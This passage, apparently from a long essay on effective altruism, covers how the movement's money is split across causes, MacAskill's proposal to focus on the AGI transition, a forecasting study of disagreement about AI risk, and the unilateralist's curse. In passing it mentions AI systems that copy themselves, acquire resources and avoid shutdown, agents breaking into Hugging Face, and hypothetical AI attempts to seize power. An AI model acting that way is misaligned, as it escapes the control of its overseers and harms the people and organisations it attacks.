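Animal welfare gets less than half the share of the money that members and leaders want for it. The share for catastrophic risks was only about 20% in 2024 and has since moved quickly towards what members said they wanted. Global health still gets the most, partly because GiveWell has tens of thousands of donors, many of whom have probably never considered themselves effective altruists. GiveWell reports that malaria was its largest area in 2025.

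Earlier trends are harder to establish. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first suggested that funders were cutting global health funding to pay for AI, but withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied missing data. One reader calculated that between 2022 and 2024, funding fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animals, which doesn't fit that explanation. Another pointed out that the data leave out many funders who support the same charities. The update also found that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants gave more money to AI than before and about the same to other risks. A reader found this puzzling, because several well-known organisations that study those other risks had shrunk.

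### One funder's judgement

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell move about 80% of the money in the estimate above. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year's total. Just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so the couple still supplied most of the money. The letter doesn't break down the total by cause, but grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million.

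A revised estimate at Coefficient Giving can matter more than thousands of individual donations. In 2023, Coefficient Giving announced a commitment to GiveWell's recommendations through 2025, which GiveWell expected to be the last. In December 2025, GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside another $175 million for its recommendations in 2026. Coefficient Giving had re-examined the minimum cost-effectiveness that GiveWell requires and now thought it was about the same as the minimum for its own global health grants. Good Ventures also had more money and wanted to spend it faster. GiveWell's recommendations will still receive just over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total.

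In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, including wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds. Oliver Habryka was among those who objected. Moskovitz answered on the EA Forum that such grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation as well as costing money. That is a reasonable limit for a private donor to set, but it means diversification can't guarantee that small areas keep their funding. Karnofsky had suggested that people negotiating without knowing who would be rich might want the rich person to give more to neglected areas, and these areas had very few other funders.

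Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of charities that work on the effective altruism movement. In May 2024 it recommended a grant of about $23 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has since taken over EA Funds. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)* (2024) lists this grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". An organisation that promotes effective altruism in general therefore got much of its money from a budget meant to reduce catastrophic risks. This gives people who care about other causes a reason to ask whether the Centre changed its advice to please the funder, though the grant doesn't show that it did.

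### Money from the AI boom

Employees and investors who own shares in AI companies may soon make the movement less dependent on one couple. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) expected hundreds of people to have very large sums to donate, totalling billions of dollars. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. He thought the shares could be worth ten times as much if AI transforms the world within a decade. Coefficient Giving also expects a surge in donations from the AI boom and has expanded the team that works with other donors from two people to ten.

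An invented example shows how much this could change the split. Suppose the movement now spends $1.5 billion a year, divided as in the table, and new donors add $1 billion, with 70% for catastrophic risks, 15% for global health and 15% for animals. The share for catastrophic risks would rise from 30% to 46%, about what the leaders wanted in 2024. The share for global health would fall from 50% to 36%, even though it would receive $150 million more. Its supporters should count that as a loss only if they care about their cause's share rather than what the money can buy.

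More donors won't necessarily mean more independent judgement. People who made their money at AI companies may share opinions about which safety work is useful, and some will own shares that would lose value if governments halted AI development. A group that campaigns for a halt might have more trouble persuading them than a group that works with the companies would.

Funders have to make trade-offs even when their budgets grow. Coefficient Giving says that nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026, but that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Its grantmakers' time is also scarce, and some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year on safety teams at AI companies.

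### Attention and the movement's institutions

Organisations also decide which causes newcomers hear about. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Some forum members regretted this because people who cared about other causes would lose their main source of career advice. 80,000 Hours thought AGI might arrive soon enough to justify the change, and kept its existing pages on other problems. The cuts to its job board in 2026 narrowed its focus further.

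The Centre for Effective Altruism took a different approach, often called "principles-first", of promoting the movement's way of choosing causes ahead of any particular cause. MacAskill strongly agreed with this approach but worried that in practice it could become an excuse to keep promoting the same causes as before. David Reinstein, a reader, did not see how the approach connected to that worry and asked for a prominent example. Another reader, zdgroff, thought the principles were easier to demonstrate with a wide range of causes and would be concerned if more than 50 to 60% of the discussion were about AI.

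In his October 2025 post, MacAskill proposed a "third way" for effective altruism, in which the movement would also try to make the transition to a world with AGI go well. Besides preventing AI from seizing power, this would include preventing people from using AI to stage coups, deciding what character AI systems should have, working out whether they can be harmed, and governing space. He was arguing against some people in AI safety who regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that had done its job, and against others who wanted it to return to global health, animals and effective giving.

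He suggested giving these newer areas about 30% or more of the movement's introductory courses. Perhaps 15% of members would work mainly on them at first, rising to 30% or more, and about half of public debate online would cover the transition to AGI. He thought another person in a neglected area would generally do more good than another technical safety researcher, who could already earn around $1 million a year at some companies. But he conceded that the newer areas had few organisations to join, so most people would have to prepare for them while doing something else.

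Nick Laing objected that MacAskill was judging the movement by its new ideas and overlooking what it was achieving, such as GiveWell raising $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that the aim was to do the most good, and that a movement with the wrong priorities could do much less good than it might have. Another commenter, cb, agreed that the newer areas might be as important as AI safety but thought them much harder to work on, because early researchers get so little feedback that they could easily achieve nothing or send a field in the wrong direction. cb also suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it.

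Others debated whether work on anything else matters until AI is under control. RobertM, a commenter who works on AI safety, expected superintelligence to take decisions out of human hands, for good or ill, in which case most of the newer areas would matter only if they helped make it friendly. Toby Ord replied to that general line of thought with an example in which there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Completely solving either problem raises it to 10%, but halving both risks raises it to 55% × 55%, or about 30%, and is probably easier. This is a strong argument for dividing effort if the risk of people wasting the future's value is large and they can reduce it before AGI arrives.

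Wei Dai doubted that they could. He thought some of these problems, such as whether AIs are conscious, might take decades of philosophy, and so might be impossible to solve without a long pause. He also worried that a new movement would create people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions, and that these people would make a pause harder to win. MacAskill favoured slowing down too, but thought the first months of delay were the most valuable. In his view, extending a delay from six months to a year was at least as valuable as extending one from ten years to twenty. Dai answered that if a good future requires solving every problem correctly, a short delay that leaves time to solve only some of them may achieve little.

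Some readers were more concerned with who decides what gets attention. Charlie Guthmann, who had spent much of his time at college organising a local group, complained that members had no vote and that the surest route to influence, apart from having money, was to move to San Francisco, Washington or Oxford. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, invited people to apply for money to build up the areas on MacAskill's list, and said his team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for.

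## Do debates change minds, and who should act when they do not?

Twenty-two paid participants who disagreed about AI risk spent two months in 2023 trying to find out why, with help from moderators. Their views differed almost as much at the end as at the start. People in AI safety often have to decide what to do while colleagues still think they are wrong, and one person can make some of those decisions for everybody.

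### The persuasion tournament and its sequel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events a year or two ahead. The institute rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and extensive debate barely narrowed the gap.

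Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up that tested this in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and then look together for evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

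The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. They had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, the institute wanted 11 people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views.

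The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
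| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate fell slightly, but little of the fall was due to the sceptics. Six members of the group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

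Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains the result, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out the first argument on that group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Listing the conditions an outcome requires can make it look unlikely. If an outcome depends on ten conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met, it has only an 11% chance of happening. A person's estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether they start by listing the conditions for survival or for extinction.

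The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that when humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out.

### Why no single question closed the gap

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

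The sceptics gave METR a 1% chance of finding this, though they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if it did. Arithmetic also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a one in ten chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates would then already be above 0.1%. METR's 2026 report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face is relevant to this crux but doesn't clearly settle it, since an AI that can attack a company may still be unable to survive without its operator.

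Several popular topics were useless as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether AI speeds up economic growth in the next few years and whether governments require companies to test their models. Both groups would respond more to respected peers changing their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if leading alignment researchers revised their views, and the sceptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible for each person, but good arguments will spread slowly if everyone waits for their own side to move first.

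If a catastrophe means extinction and only people alive today count, the AI grant in the earlier example saves an expected 96 lives on the sceptics' final estimate and 16,000 on the concerned group's, compared with 200 for the malaria grant. The sceptics would therefore prefer the malaria grant and the concerned group the AI grant, just as they would have before their two months of discussion.

The groups were closer on policy than these figures suggest. Many sceptics thought their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

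### How the forecasts have fared

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

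The experts were more accurate on AI, but overall the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical. Both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked much better than relying on one person, which is a reason to pool judgements even when nobody is persuaded.

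People with accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. So although the Olympiad result is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is improving, it doesn't show that 3% was a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.38%.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was harsher on the concerned side, writing that an argument that fails to move intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. The reader also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. That is a serious worry, but the failure to persuade these particular sceptics is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute picked them because their forecasts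 were still below 1% in a tournament full of arguments about AI, so they were likely to be harder to persuade than superforecasters in general.

Other adversarial collaborations seem to change minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. These are the scholars' own impressions. Scholars can often run an experiment that both sides accept, which nobody can do for a catastrophe in 2100.

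### Debates on the forum

The EA Forum has tried to make changes of mind visible. During a debate week, members mark how much they agree or disagree with a statement on a line across the top of the site, and can move their mark as they read. In October 2024 the statement was that spending an extra $100 million on animal welfare would be better than spending it on global health, and the votes leaned towards animal welfare. In March 2025 members debated whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

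A change in the average vote doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 100 people vote on a scale from −5 to +5 and average zero, and then 50 latecomers all vote +2. The average rises to 0.67 although nobody has changed their vote. Comparing each person's first and last votes is more useful, but it still misses everyone who read the arguments and never voted. No money depended on the result of the 2024 vote either. Members didn't have $100 million to allocate, so the vote could matter only by influencing people who did.

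Discussions between two opponents produce fewer numbers but can show more clearly what they disagree about. In December 2022 Paul Christiano debated Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in writing. Alfour had misunderstood Christiano's plan for using some AIs to supervise others, and Christiano corrected him. They agreed that an AI with something as simple as a notebook can reason in ways that studying the AI alone would not reveal. But they disagreed about whether researchers can test alignment methods safely before the methods are needed. Christiano thought they usually could, while Alfour expected the methods to fail once AIs were working in the real world.

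Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5 to 50% of total investment in AI, and Alfour predicted 1 to 5%. Christiano also thought failed attempts by AIs to seize power would frighten companies into slowing down, and he expected a delay of one to two years in the typical case where things go badly. The accidents of 2026 were less extreme than such attempts and led to pauses of weeks, so his prediction remains untested.

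Christiano, in the exchange over RLHF, and Manheim, in the 2023 pause debate, also each revised a particular belief, but neither switched sides. Debates like these seem to correct particular beliefs more often than they change conclusions. A corrected belief can still affect what someone does, especially if the decision was close.

### Is criticism welcome but ignored?

The 2022 contest for criticism of the movement attracted more than 300 entries. The top prizes went to work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and to a review of a well-known method for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Another entry warned that relying on Sam Bankman-Fried's money gave the movement a conflict of interest. His company, FTX, went bankrupt about six weeks after the organisers announced the winners. The entry had identified a weakness that the movement could have taken more seriously, though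 it did not predict fraud.

In January 2023 an anonymous group of members complained that effective altruists welcome shallow criticism but resist criticism that would change how the movement is run. Scott Alexander had made nearly the opposite complaint the year before. He thought members were less comfortable with specific criticism than with sweeping attacks on the movement, which they enjoyed because they didn't have to do anything in particular in response.

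The record partly supports both. Specific criticism has changed decisions several times. GiveWell adjusted its estimate for deworming after the Happier Lives Institute found a flaw in it, the institute cut its own estimate for StrongMinds after others criticised that figure, and 80,000 Hours removed some of the job listings that Remmelt Ellen objected to. In each case critics had identified a number or a listing that one organisation could change by itself. Complaints about who holds power have achieved less. Members still have no vote on how the movement is run, and Fodor was still making his 2019 argument four years later.

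This doesn't prove that the movement ignores deep criticism, because some deep criticism is wrong and should change nothing. Deep criticism is also harder to act on. An organisation can correct a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but nobody has the authority to make the movement more democratic. A fairer test would be whether organisations publish their reasons for rejecting major criticisms, so that others can judge those reasons.

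### The unilateralist's curse

Some disagreements that survive discussion are about an action that any one of several people could take alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that well-meaning people will act too often in such cases. Their examples include Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many landowners could have done this before him. It took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, and the rabbits became a national pest.

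Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does harm. Five people each estimate its value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person will think the project is good only if her error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five correctly reject it is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them approves and goes ahead. With ten people, the chance rises to 82%. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards action, but the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic estimate is above zero.

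If any one person can block a project, the problem is reversed. Suppose the project is worth +1 and needs all five people to agree, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. There is then a 58% chance that somebody vetoes it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that fails unless every signatory ratifies it.

They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, or to veto alone, by enough to remove the bias. There are several ways to do this, and the same five people show how they compare:

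| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on her own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may act, but only if her estimate is above +1 | 11% | 3% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All five pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

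Someone can follow the second rule without talking to anyone. She imagines that her vote is decisive because everyone else has considered the project and decided against it, then asks whether it still seems worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how good projects usually are, she should act only if she estimates the project's value to be at least 0.54 when two people could act, or at least 1 when four could.

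Pooling information works best in the example, but it needs the most communication, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. Voting requires less of people, because they have to follow the result but don't have to believe it's right. If a vote is impractical, each person can try to predict how it would go and act accordingly. People can also defer to an existing law or custom, or agree to wait. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists stopped certain genetic experiments until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines.

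One objection is that progress often depends on people who ignore their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. They accept that more conformity would make things worse where people are already too timid.

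### Should peers adopt each other's beliefs?

The curse would disappear if people who disagreed always reached the same estimate. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people must do so if they are perfectly rational, start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration knew roughly what their opponents thought and did not converge, so at least one of these conditions failed. Their contrasting precedents suggest that they started from different assumptions.

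An outsider who trusts both groups equally might average their estimates. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, gives about 1.7%. At either figure the AI grant in the earlier example beats the malaria grant, so this outsider has a reason to fund AI safety. A sceptic would answer that the two groups don't deserve equal trust, and the forecasting record is too short to settle that.

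### A safety project that colleagues call harmful

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that she thinks makes models more honest. She estimates the value of publishing it at +1. Four colleagues who have seen the method think publication would do harm, because companies would use it to build better products and develop powerful AI sooner.

She publishes if she acts on her own view, but not if the five of them vote. If they pool their estimates, the decision depends on how harmful the others think publication would be. If each of the other four puts its value at −0.2, the average is +0.04 and she should just about go ahead. If each puts it at −1, the average is −0.6 and she shouldn't. So before anyone votes, they should find out how strongly the four object and whether they think publication is harmful or merely useless.

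Consulting first also gives the group time to test whether the method makes a model more capable as well as more honest. The researcher can keep working in the meantime, as long as she keeps the results private. She can still publish next year if she waits, but she can't undo publishing now.

She also needs to decide whose opinions to count. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among people able to take an action can be skewed, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. This is likely in AI, since many people who think capabilities research is dangerous refuse to work at AI companies. If the researcher asks only colleagues at such a company, she will hear too little opposition. But someone like Ellen, who thinks technical safety research at these companies is generally harmful, would object to almost any project there, so she would learn little about this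 one from his objection. She would learn most from an objection by someone who usually supports such work.

The curse matters less for a decision like taking an ordinary job at an AI company, since the employee can leave and somebody else would probably have filled the post. It matters much more when a small group founds a frontier AI company, because rivals may speed up in response and might not slow down again if the founders change their minds.

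Funding can produce either problem. If a project needs money from only one of five independent funders, a harmful project worth −1 will find a backer 58% of the time. If a project needs all five members of a committee to agree, a good one worth +1 will go unfunded just as often. A field with one dominant funder may have both problems at once, with too many cheap projects that a researcher can carry out alone and too few expensive ones that need the funder's approval. Someone who follows the principle of conformity should therefore be slower to publish a risky result alone and slower to block a project that most of her colleagues support.

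None of the rules in the table helps much if everyone makes the same mistake. If the five people's errors were identical, a majority vote would approve the harmful project 16% of the time, no better than one person deciding alone. Effective altruists read many of the same essays and often depend on the same funder, so five colleagues who agree may amount to only two or three independent opinions. Before relying on their verdict, the researcher could ask each of them privately for an estimate, and also ask at least one person outside the movement.
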